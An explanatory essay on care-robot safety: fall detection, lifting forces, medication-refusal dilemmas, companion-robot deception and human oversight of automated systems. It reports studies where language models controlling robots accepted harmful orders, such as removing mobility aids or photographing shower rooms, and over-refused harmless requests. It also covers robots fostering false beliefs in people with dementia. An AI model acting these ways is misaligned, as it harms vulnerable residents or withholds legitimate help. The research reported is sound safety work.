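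Researchers have tested mobility robots in Japanese care homes. Yasuhisa Hirata of Tohoku University reports in *活力ある社会を創る適応自在AIロボット群* that trials there produced a framework for robots to help flexibly with moving about, staff work and rehabilitation. That flexibility is useful, but a home deciding whether to let residents lean on such a robot would also want to know how often residents fell while using it.

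When a care robot lifts a resident, it also has to handle a heavy load. If she slides sideways or grabs the bed rail, her weight shifts, and a robot arm that held her comfortably may press hard on one spot. A carer who steps in to help may put a hand where the arm is about to close.

AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care), developed at Waseda University in Tokyo, is among the most ambitious attempts at this work. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funds the project, and JST's *Progress Report* explains that the robot has to move gently around people and handle specialised tools for treatment.

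The project's five-year milestone was for its robots to fold laundry, stir food, move a person into a wheelchair, help with meals and monitor health. Its leader, Shigeki Sugano, reports in *一人に一台一生寄り添うスマートロボット* that two versions, Dry-AIREC and AIREC-Basic, carried out the various tasks. Another version, with a body closer to living tissue, is unfinished. Sugano's team considers its component technologies established but has yet to integrate them all.

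This is the team's own assessment, and reaching a milestone shows that a robot has done a task once, but not how reliably it can do it with frail people. Reuters saw AIREC roll a man onto his side in a demonstration in February 2025. The robot then weighed 150 kilograms, and Sugano expected it to be ready for care and medical facilities around 2030. The Korea Daily reports that his colleague Tamon Miyake presented further work on turning and dressing people at a forum in October 2026. To judge whether the robot is ready, a care home would need to know how many times it had been tried with people like the home's residents, and in how many of those attempts somebody had to intervene.

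### Missed falls and false alarms

Fall detectors are much closer to ordinary use, and the evidence on them is better, but it also shows that staged tests can be misleading. In 2007, Bourke and colleagues recorded 240 falls that healthy young volunteers staged under supervision, and 240 everyday movements by older people. A single threshold on trunk acceleration separated the falls from the everyday movements perfectly. However, the researchers tested the threshold on the same falls they had used to set it, and young people falling on request are a poor substitute for the people who need the alarm.

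Bagalà and colleagues (2012) tested 13 published detection methods on 29 real falls by high-risk patients. Palmerini and colleagues (2020) trained and tested a learned model on a larger set of 143 real falls.

| | Bourke and colleagues | Bagalà and colleagues | Palmerini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 240, staged by young volunteers | 29, real | 143, real |
| Method | One threshold | 13 published methods | Learned model, best version |
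| Share of falls detected | 100% | 57% on average, 83% at best | Over 80% |
| False alarms | None in 240 movements | 3 to 85 in day-long recordings of three patients | 0.56 per hour |

Real falls vary more than staged ones. An older person may slide off a chair, clutch at a table on the way down or sink slowly against a wall, and these falls might not produce a large jolt. Sitting down heavily in an armchair can, so a threshold low enough to detect the gentlest falls also sets off false alarms.

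Falls are rare, as targets are in a town, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 50 residents each fall 1.5 times a year, for a total of 75 falls. A detector that finds 80% of them raises 60 correct alarms. If it also raises 0.56 false alarms per hour for each resident, day and night, that adds about 245,000 false alarms a year, so roughly one alarm in 4,000 is correct. The true proportion would probably be higher, because people move less at night. Even if a higher threshold removed nine in ten of the false alarms, staff would still receive about 67 a day, and the detector would miss more falls.

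Designers can reduce false alarms further by making the system wait to see whether the person gets up. This delays the alarm, and the system may miss someone who is injured but still moving on the floor.

Bed sensors avoid part of the problem by reporting an earlier, more common event. The Japanese company Technos Japan sells one that notifies staff when a resident sits up, leaves the bed or is absent, and lets them check by camera. ITmedia NEWS reports that room visits halved and falls dropped by a fifth in facilities that installed it. An earlier warning could well prevent falls, but these figures are weak evidence without the number of falls or a comparison group. A drop from 20 falls one year to 16 the next, for example, could be chance.

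Such systems also depend on assumptions about the room. At a short-stay care home in central Japan, staff have to change the settings of their room monitor whenever a new resident arrives or somebody raises or lowers a bed, according to a report the home made to Gifu Prefecture. Both happen often in short-stay care. If a busy carer forgets, the monitor may keep running with the wrong settings, and there may be no visible sign of the problem until it fails to detect someone.

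Bathrooms are particularly hard to monitor, because cameras are least welcome there and people may take off a wearable alarm before they wash. Yet in a survey of 104 older Koreans reported by The Korea Daily, safety checks during bathing and toilet use were the most wanted function, at 32.7%.

### How many people have care robots injured?

No public register appears to count injuries from care robots as a group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. A robot that carries drinks or folds laundry is generally not a medical device, so an accident with one may never be recorded there. The FDA also warns that the reports can be incomplete or unverified, and that they can't be used alone to calculate an injury rate. Recall records are also incomplete, since a developer can often fix a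 handful of prototypes without announcing a recall.

Surgical robots have a far longer record. Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) found 10,624 reports about them in MAUDE for the years 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. A report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm, and surgery is dangerous even without one. The longer record reflects how many surgical robots hospitals use and the legal duty to report serious events. The FDA has also linked falls from ordinary patient hoists, which contain no learned policy, to head injuries, fractures and deaths.

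The short list for care robots provides little evidence that they are safe. Few are in use, and most of those do light work with staff or researchers nearby. Infobae reports that ZEALS plans to build 100 D1s by March 2027 and accumulate 10,000 hours of operation. That is only a little more than one robot would log running nonstop for a year. Minor injuries are also easy to miss. If a robot bruises someone while pulling on a sleeve, staff may record the bruise but not its cause, and a resident with dementia may be unable to explain it.

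Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance sells cover to D1 users, and one of its managers told reporters that the robots could harm people or damage property. In July 2026 the company bought shares in a firm that develops AI for robots, partly to learn more about how such systems might fail. Infobae infers that the insurer is still working out how often they fail. Safety criteria are also unsettled, since Tohoku University's *Social implementation of a collective of coevolution AI robots* lists establishing them as a research task.

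The best-known allegation about humanoid robots comes from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the Californian company Figure. He sued Figure in November 2025, alleging, according to CNBC, that it fired him after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure responded that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

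Figure makes general-purpose humanoids, so the case is relevant to care only because companies hope to put such machines in homes. Independent measurements of impact force could settle the claim about skulls, whatever the reason for Gruendel's dismissal. If a robot can exert that much force, its safety depends on its software and sensors working every time.

### What do the safeguards cost?

Makers reply that they can limit the harm a robot does even when its software makes a mistake. This is sensible because nobody has to predict the mistake, but each safeguard makes the robot less useful.

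The most direct way to prevent injuries is to limit the robot's force. The D1's arms can lift only a few kilograms, and they contain sensitive sensors to help prevent injuries on contact, according to iDNES.cz's *Místo nohou kolečka. Japonci ukázali humanoidního robota*. Arms this weak can't lift a person. Arms strong enough to do so could exceed the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people. Its limits for sustained contact are 210 newtons on the back and shoulders and 220 on the thighs. Lifting a 50-kilogram woman takes about 490 newtons, so two arms sharing the load equally under her back and thighs would each exert about 245.

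Those limits cover accidental contact, so they don't forbid the lift. But a lifting robot can't rely on a simple cap on force, and its software has to distinguish a firm hold from a crushing one. The limits also come from pain tests on healthy adults, which are a poor guide to how much force a 90-year-old's skin and bones can withstand.

JST's *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime* argues that present robots are too hard and heavy to solve the safety problems of nursing, and proposes soft skin, joints and other parts. A soft body spreads the force of a collision, but the paper explains that engineers made robots rigid for accuracy and durability. A soft arm bends under a load, so its hand may not be quite where the software expects, which is a problem for tasks that need precision, such as pouring tea.

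Moving slowly makes collisions less dangerous because a robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A 100-kilogram robot carries 50 joules at one metre per second but only about 3 at a quarter of that speed. However, the slower robot takes 160 seconds instead of 40 to travel a 40-metre corridor, which matters if someone is waiting for help to use the toilet. Moving slowly also does little to prevent trapping, since a slow arm can press someone against a bed rail as hard as a fast one.

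Wheels reduce the risk of toppling, according to the D1's maker, though they also keep a robot off stairs.

Teleoperation puts human perception back into the task. Enactic engineer Naoto Mori told ITmedia NEWS that the company's arm transmits the force it senses to the operator. An operator could therefore feel a sleeve catch. But teleoperation takes a person's time, which care homes are short of. If one operator covers four robots, and each independently needs help 10% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 5% of the time. At least one resident will then have to wait, perhaps partway through being dressed. A delayed or broken link would also leave the robot to rely on its own software just when it needed the operator.

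The surest safeguard is to keep robots from touching residents, and several companies have chosen to do this. The insurance and care group SOMPO and the telecoms company NTT agreed in November 2026 to start with cleaning, laundry, meal service and carrying rather than direct physical care, according to Mynavi News' *SOMPOホールディングスとNTT、介護分野のフィジカルAI社会実装に向け協定* (2026). Ena, which is due to go on sale in 2028, will clean, do laundry and keep watch at night. Some older people would welcome this distance, as 31.7% in the Korean survey worried about a robot touching them.

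Chores like these make up about 30% of care work, according to an estimate in ITmedia NEWS, so freeing staff from them would be valuable. But robots that never touch residents still leave staff to help people move and transfer, which 115 Korean nursing-home workers rated the most burdensome of their tasks, at 72.3 points out of 100.

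## How do care robots fail when they advise, persuade or keep company?

A care robot can do harm without touching anyone, through what it says, whom it informs and what people come to believe about it. Talking companions remind their owners to take medicine, suggest walks and phone calls, and may pass information to relatives or nurses. If one gives bad advice or discloses something private, it leaves no visible injury to record, and the software may have worked as its makers intended.

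### A refused medicine

Suppose a woman with mild dementia lives alone with a robot that manages her medication. One morning she refuses to take it and asks the robot not to tell anyone. The robot can obey, insist that she take it, or report the refusal. The right choice depends on at least four things, and the robot has poor information about all of them.

| Question | What the robot may have to go on | What is often missing |
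|---|---|---|
| Can she make this decision today? | Her speech, and her answers to simple questions | Whether she understands what the tablet does and can weigh it |
| Why is she refusing? | The reason she gives, and the dispenser's record | Side effects she hasn't mentioned, or a tablet she took from another packet |
| How urgent is the dose? | The drug's name and timetable | What a missed dose would do to her in particular |
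| What did she want earlier? | Instructions that somebody entered at set-up | Whether she has changed her mind since |

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can decide for herself, even if she has dementia. To override that presumption, someone has to show that she can't understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it or communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at one time, so she may pass it in the morning and fail it when she is tired. An unwise choice doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. A robot could ask her to explain what a pill is for, but people with mild dementia can often talk fluently about things they have misunderstood.

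The robot is wrong to obey her if the tablet is an anticoagulant, which lowers her risk of a stroke, and she refuses it because she mistakenly thinks she took it at breakfast. Obeying would leave her without protection she wants. Her request for secrecy rests on the same mistake, so keeping quiet doesn't respect any decision she has really made.

A care robot is wrong to insist that a woman take a blood-pressure tablet that made her dizzy yesterday. She has a good reason to refuse, and she needs a doctor to review the dose. If the robot keeps repeating the reminder, she may take the tablet and fall, and the more she trusts the robot, the more likely this is.

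The robot would be wrong to tell the daughter about a missed dose if the tablet lowers the woman's cholesterol, she has already discussed stopping it with her doctor, and she doesn't want another argument with her daughter. Missing one dose hardly matters. If the robot tells the daughter anyway, the woman may stop confiding in it and not mention her next symptom.

She could say the same words in all three cases, so a robot that relies only on her words will get at least one case wrong.

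A designer might set a threshold for when the robot reports a refusal, as with a fall alarm. Let p be the probability that she is refusing by mistake, M the harm of a missed dose she would have wanted, and B the harm of breaking her confidence when she is not mistaken. If a report always prevents the missed dose, reporting does less expected harm than silence when pM > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(B + M). If missing the anticoagulant is 20 times as bad as breaking her confidence, the robot should report at any probability above 1/21, or about 5%. If missing the cholesterol tablet is a tenth as bad as breaking her confidence, the threshold is about 91%.

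The formula shows why urgency matters so much, but someone still has to choose the values 20 and one tenth. Many people would also say that no one may trade a competent adult's confidence against her health in this way.

In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton say robots need ethical guidance for decisions such as whether to dispense medicine that a patient hasn't requested. They suggest software that weighs the agent's character, the deed and its consequences, then classes each possible action as obligatory, permissible or prohibited. This would make the robot's reasons easier to inspect, but it wouldn't give the robot the facts it needs to apply the rules. For example, a robot can't follow a rule about competent refusals if it can't tell whether a patient is competent to refuse. The team's pilot study, with 11 older adults and 9 family carers,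 was about conversation and emotional support, so it didn't test the proposal on decisions about medicine.

The woman and her doctor could remove some of the difficulty by agreeing, while she is still able to decide, which medicines the robot will report, after how many missed doses, and to whom. On the morning she refuses, the robot could remind her of the agreement, ask for her reason and offer to call a pharmacist. It should never promise secrecy it won't keep. The agreement doesn't settle what the robot should do if she has changed her mind. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that wishes someone formed before dementia should generally prevail over those she expresses later. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the interests of the person who exists now. Designers who make a robot follow stored instructions are in effect adopting Dworkin's position, even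 if they don't know about the dispute.

### Orders that a robot should refuse

The woman in this example means no harm. Robots may also receive instructions from a careless visitor, an abusive relative or a confused resident, and makers increasingly use language models to interpret these instructions. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024; published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, 2025) examined how such models respond.

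One part of the study tested for discrimination by having two older models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, choose a robot's behaviour towards people described in a few words. For most people, the models chose a happy or surprised face for the robot, but Mistral 7B chose a sad one for anybody described as "old" or "elderly". When asked to choose somebody to help cook dinner, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose a non-disabled person, even over people whose disability wouldn't stop them cooking.

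The other part covered 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and poisoning. The researchers told four chatbots available in December 2023 that they were controlling a robot with arms, and asked them to rate each task as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat, running Llama 2, accepted 10 harmful tasks, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted 8, Gemini accepted 3 and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids without permission.

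The instruction to move the aids into a corner sounds like tidying up, but whether it is depends on who needs the walking frame and whether she agreed, and the instruction didn't mention her permission. Wording mattered elsewhere too, as all four chatbots rejected "sexual predation" by name, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Someone who wants to misuse a robot in a care home is unlikely to name the crime when instructing it.

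Azeem and colleagues count a chatbot as unsafe if it accepts even one harmful task. That is a reasonable test for ruling a system out, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would misbehave, since each chatbot rated the tasks once per version of the prompt, in text, with no robot. The researchers call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine, according to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study (Lindahl, 2025).

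Those chatbots are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the same tasks with 2026 models. The closest equivalent, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a hospital room with three patients. The models, released between January 2024 and April 2026, received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an alarm or give one patient another's medicine. Another language model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, 54.4% of responses did, and the rate for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

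Newer and larger models tended to do better. They still had more trouble with orders that resembled ordinary clinical work, such as adjusting a device or delaying a response, than with open theft or destruction. One order was to increase a patient's oxygen supply immediately, which might be right if it came from a doctor. In some of the violations, therefore, the model failed to check who was giving the order.

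Refusing more often isn't a complete remedy, because models also refuse harmless requests. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote every instruction in a harmless form, and models refused 11.9% of these on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from one of the safest families, refused 33.5%. They also reminded the 17 worst models to behave responsibly, but this lowered the violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one small medical model began refusing 96.3% of harmless requests.

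A model's answers in conversation may also poorly predict its behaviour when it controls a robot arm. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot. Giving them the same list of objects as in the text version didn't make them refuse more often. On a real two-armed robot, six models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they set the gripper's position. Three of them also controlled the joints directly in 252 trials, and refused in 41% of those.

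In the 174 real trials where a model went ahead with the can, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models named these hazards in text. The study used one wording per task and no care tasks, so its percentages don't carry over to care homes. But it weakens any assurance based on a chatbot's sensible answers. None of the three studies tested whether a current model controlling a real robot would obey an instruction to take away somebody's walking frame.

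Protecting patients' data may also make a care robot easier to misuse. Respess and colleagues want the robot's language model to run offline on local equipment to keep that data private. This usually means using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In Nakao and Takemoto's tests, the median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones.

### Deception and attachment

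Even a robot that refuses every harmful order might wrong the person it keeps company. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that replacing genuine social interaction with robot imitations is "not only misguided, but actually unethical". The argument is roughly that a companion robot comforts a lonely person because she feels that it cares about her and is pleased to see her. Neither is true, so her comfort depends on a false belief. Giving her that belief in place of a relationship wrongs her, even if she feels better.

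The first step is doubtful, because people can enjoy a robot while knowing what it is, as they enjoy a novel. Some older people clearly do know, though they aren't satisfied with the relationship. According to The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis*, a research overview from McMaster University found that older adults preferred a robot that could interact like a real person, yet saw a relationship with a humanoid robot as counterfeit.

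This reply is weaker for people with dementia. The researcher Wei Qi Koh says in AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’* that some people thought a robot pet had died when its battery ran out. Someone may also understand that a robot cat is a machine but forget a few days later, so telling them once isn't enough.

Human carers also deceive people with dementia. They change the subject or tell a white lie to spare someone distress, and many people consider this part of good care, so it is hard to condemn all deception by robots. But a carer chooses a lie for one person at a particular moment and can drop it if it upsets that person, whereas a manufacturer builds the same illusion into every robot it sells.

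Sparrow (2015) argues in *Robots in aged care* that welfare includes objective goods as well as happiness, above all respect and recognition, which he says robots can't provide. If he is right, showing that users are content, or that they all know the robot is a machine, wouldn't answer his objection. A critic can reply that respect may come from whoever arranged the robot and still visits, but that reply applies only to users who have such a visitor.

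Technology and Society's *Taking Care With Caregiving Robots* (2022) points out that makers give many care robots soft fur or childlike eyes to win affection, and that this affection leaves people vulnerable to whoever programs the robot. A companion robot that has learned when its owner feels lonely could more easily sell her things. People usually benefit from their attachments to pets and favourite armchairs, and attachment to a robot becomes a failure only when it crowds out other people, when a company exploits it, or when the robot disappears.

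### Human contact, privacy and control

Sparrow and Sparrow also expect that, even if robots only do chores, economic pressure will lead care providers to cut staff as robots save hours, so residents will see fewer people. They note that a socially isolated person may look forward to talking to the cleaner. Fifteen minutes a day with a cleaner adds up to about 91 hours a year. Companies that give robots the laundry and the floors to keep them away from residents' bodies may therefore be automating jobs that brought a person into the room.

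Some people have no human company for a robot to replace. In Australia, 44% of older people's households in 2002–03 consisted of one person, according to figures that Sparrow and Sparrow themselves cite. But a council that buys robots for isolated people may then feel less need to pay for visitors who could have kept them company.

Many people would leave the choice to the older person, because she may sometimes prefer a machine to a stranger and overruling her would be disrespectful. Sparrow accepts that her choice can justify using a robot, but warns that emphasizing this possibility could help bring about the future he fears. If everyone assumes that older people are happy with robots, the human alternative may disappear, leaving them little to choose from. The Sparrows' test in 2006 was to have older people deliberate about whether they want such robots. That gives them a say before the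 purchase, when it can still affect what is on offer.

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey raised six concerns in *Granny and the robots* (2012): less human contact, a feeling of being treated as an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception and infantilisation, and the question of when older people should be allowed to control a robot. They were more hopeful than the Sparrows, and concluded that robots could make older people less dependent if introduced with foresight and careful guidelines.

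A robot that listens for requests also picks up arguments, visitors and phone calls. But Sparrow and Sparrow suggest that some people might rather have a robot look in occasionally than have cameras fixed in their living rooms. Monitoring may also let people stay at home who would otherwise have to move into care, where they would have even less privacy. Whether this is fair depends on whether they chose the monitoring themselves and can turn it off.

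People can lose control to a robot gradually. A robot that reads out a checklist every morning may teach a capable person to wait for instructions. Technology and Society therefore recommends that the robot speak up only when someone skips something important, such as a medicine. This leaves the person as independent as possible, but the reminder comes later. User control also has limits, because a resident who can command a robot could send it into a neighbour's room.

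These disputes mix questions that research could answer with questions that it can't.

| Worry | What evidence could settle | What remains a moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | How many users believe the robot cares about them, and how often they forget it is a machine | Whether comfort that rests on a false belief is good for someone |
| Attachment | Whether users withdraw from other people, or buy what the robot recommends | Whether makers may design a product to win affection |
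| Human contact | Whether visits and staff hours fall after robots arrive | How much human company a society owes its older members |
| Privacy | What data leave the home, and who sees them | Whether greater safety can justify monitoring someone who objects |
| Control | Whether users do less for themselves over time | When anyone may override a person whose capacity is in doubt |

Trials that measure loneliness or wellbeing address parts of the middle column. A large benefit would strengthen the case for robots but wouldn't refute Sparrow, and a disappointing result wouldn't show that the robots had wronged anyone.

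### How one developer answered these worries

ElliQ is a talking companion for older people who live alone. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, has published its own ethical code, which the preprint *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses. The preprint is dated August 1, and a scholar at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, led the work. Two of the seven authors, the chief executive and a product lead at Intuition Robotics, wrote or contributed to the documents being analysed. The preprint is therefore good evidence of what the developers intended, but it is not an independent evaluation.

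The team decided against trying to make ElliQ pass for human. It looks like a desk lamp and has no face. It uses ordinary conversational manners, but the code forbids it to misrepresent itself as a person, and it is supposed to remind users that it is a robot, especially if it detects that they are confused. Reminders answer the deception argument better than a notice on the box, because users may forget what the notice said. They work only if the software recognises confusion, and the preprint gives no figures on how often it does.

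To limit overdependence, ElliQ restricts how often it starts a conversation each day and encourages users to contact other people. The code also rules out using the relationship to sell users more products and services. However, the daily limit applies only to conversations the robot starts, so a lonely user could still talk to it all day by starting every conversation herself.

The code describes the robot's power to "promote and drive human behavior change" and notes that users often trust and follow recommendations they never asked for. As a check on this, ElliQ needs the user's agreement before it promotes a goal that a family carer has suggested. Medication instructions are different, because health professionals set them if the user connects the robot to their service. The developers also debated whether a relative who pays for the robot should have any claim on its data, which they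 called a question of the AI's loyalty. They decided that the user controls the data and that ElliQ shares it only with the user's explicit and specific permission.

These rules conflict in the case of the refused medicine. If the woman never gave permission to share missed doses, the rule on data requires ElliQ to keep quiet, even about an anticoagulant. The rule on wellbeing requires it always to act in her best interest, which may mean calling someone. Under the published code, the user's benefit is "always paramount" and her wishes also guide all decisions, but the code doesn't rank the two. The company's more detailed internal guidance may rank them. In the code, the company also promises to make sure that users truly understand what they consent to, which becomes harder as dementia progresses.

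Washington State's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, began reimbursing the ElliQ robot in 2026. Yet Berlinger and colleagues note that there are no long-term datasets on how older adults use AI tools. A state that pays for the robot could ask for some of the missing evidence, such as how much time users spend with it and whether they phone their friends more or less than before.

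### When the maker closes

None of the six principles in ElliQ's code covers what happens to users if its maker goes out of business. Owners of Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about $800 and held conversations through a language model on remote servers, have already faced this problem. In December 2024, its American maker, Embodied, told customers that it was closing after an investor pulled out. Without the servers, Moxie would lose its main functions, and parents had to explain to their children why the robot would stop talking. Embodied said it couldn't offer most owners refunds.

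Moxie was useful only while a company could keep paying for remote servers, a weakness that no test of the robot itself would reveal. Its sensors, training and objective had not failed. Moxie was made for children, but an older person who relies on a companion robot for reminders and conversation could lose both on the same day. If she has dementia, she may think the silent robot has died, as some owners of robot pets did when the battery ran out.

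Makers could reduce the harm by keeping reminders and emergency calls on the device, setting aside money to keep the servers running through a notice period, or leaving the server software with a third party. Embodied later released software that let owners run a replacement server at home. Owners needed some technical skill to set it up, and they had to update the robot before the original servers shut down. Most people with dementia would need a relative or carer to do this for them before the deadline.

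## Can a person watching the machine catch its mistakes?

Makers of weapons and of care robots often answer doubts about their software by promising that a person will supervise it. To prevent harm, that person needs a working link to the machine, time to act, information the machine lacks, the authority to stop it, and the willingness to disagree with it. If any of these is missing, the others may not help.

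| Need | Weapons | Care robots |
|---|---|---|
| Working link | Jamming often cuts it, and some drones have none | A carer in the room can press a stop button, while a remote operator depends on the home's internet connection |
| Time | About a minute for some missile crews, seconds for a drone's last approach | A second or less during a lift, perhaps hours after a refused tablet |
| Information | Reports from scouts and other units, if these arrive | Knowing the resident, asking her, feeling her arm stiffen |
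| Authority | Set by commanders and rules of engagement | Set by the home, the family or the maker |
| Readiness to disagree | Lower if training teaches crews to trust the system | Lower after months without trouble |

### When nobody can reach the machine

Operators can't recall a drone that has no radio receiver, like those Ukrainian investigators describe at Zaporizhzhia. Armies accept this because an enemy can't jam a drone that has no radio link. The limits commanders set before launch can't account for anything the commanders learn later.

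A link is of little use if the supervisor has no time to use it. If one person oversees 20 drones and each proposes a target every five minutes, a new proposal arrives every 15 seconds on average.

Home robots usually have better communication links. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid, and said its staff would remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do alone, if the owner agreed. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried one that a remote operator controlled throughout, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Because a person was controlling the robot, her test doesn't show whether someone who is only monitoring a learned policy would notice it going wrong.

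Remote operators are also too slow to prevent some accidents. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react, and her command takes 0.1 seconds to return. An arm moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 18 centimetres in those 0.6 seconds. The robot therefore has to stop by itself when it meets unexpected resistance, even if an operator is watching.

### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

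During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, even though they had the authority to hold fire. The Patriot's software classified objects on radar using rules that people had programmed, not a learned policy, but the shootdowns are relevant here because people trusted a wrong classification.

On March 23, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the soldiers had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed the rules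 of engagement.

The programmed criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. The plane should have automatically identified itself as friendly, but the equipment for this had a fault that the plane's crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about the surrounding airspace. The inquiry concluded that better information would have made them more likely to recognise the plane. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed, but a real missile could have killed them while they waited.

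Commanders then kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

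Hawley, an Army psychologist who had warned about such accidents in 1992, argues that people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely needs them to step in. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024/2025) puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor developed the software. Tests had shown that a Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed the problem or included it in the operators' training. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. The two explanations are compatible, since a supervisor is unlikely to catch a fault in a minute if nobody has told her it exists.

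After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to get permission first. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm on that occasion.

### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail.

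After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Reliance on AI may therefore rise with a little knowledge of it before falling with much more.

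But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, so these figures measure reliance on advice more than bias. Many participants had good reason to take advice, because the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have given 2.5.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring bias. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the algorithm was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the other group.

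Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, a description that made almost no difference to the public. However, the cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years later, and got 77% of practice answers right, compared with the public's 52%. The model adjusts for the practice scores but can't separate training from the other differences.

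Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. Kahn and colleagues count about as many trials for the cadets as there were easy rounds with AI advice. If half of that advice was right, the cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of the correct advice, which is hard to believe if they took the task seriously.

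Rejecting correct output can be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane and that the crew rejected the identification under stress. In Ding's account, Aegis may have moved the airliner's track number to another aircraft, so crew members who asked about the airliner received data on a plane that was coming in to land. It is therefore unclear whether the crew distrusted the machine or misunderstood it.

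The aircraft experiments tested only bad suggestions, but a machine can also fail by not reporting something it should. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with no aid. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more such errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

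### Approving targets in Gaza

As a decision-support system, Israel's Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. The dispute is about how much people check its targets before approving them.

Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war made the allegation, Progressive Hub notes in its repost of the investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Longreads (2024) reproduces the investigation's report that, early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and no duty to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10%, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

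The Israeli military replies that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

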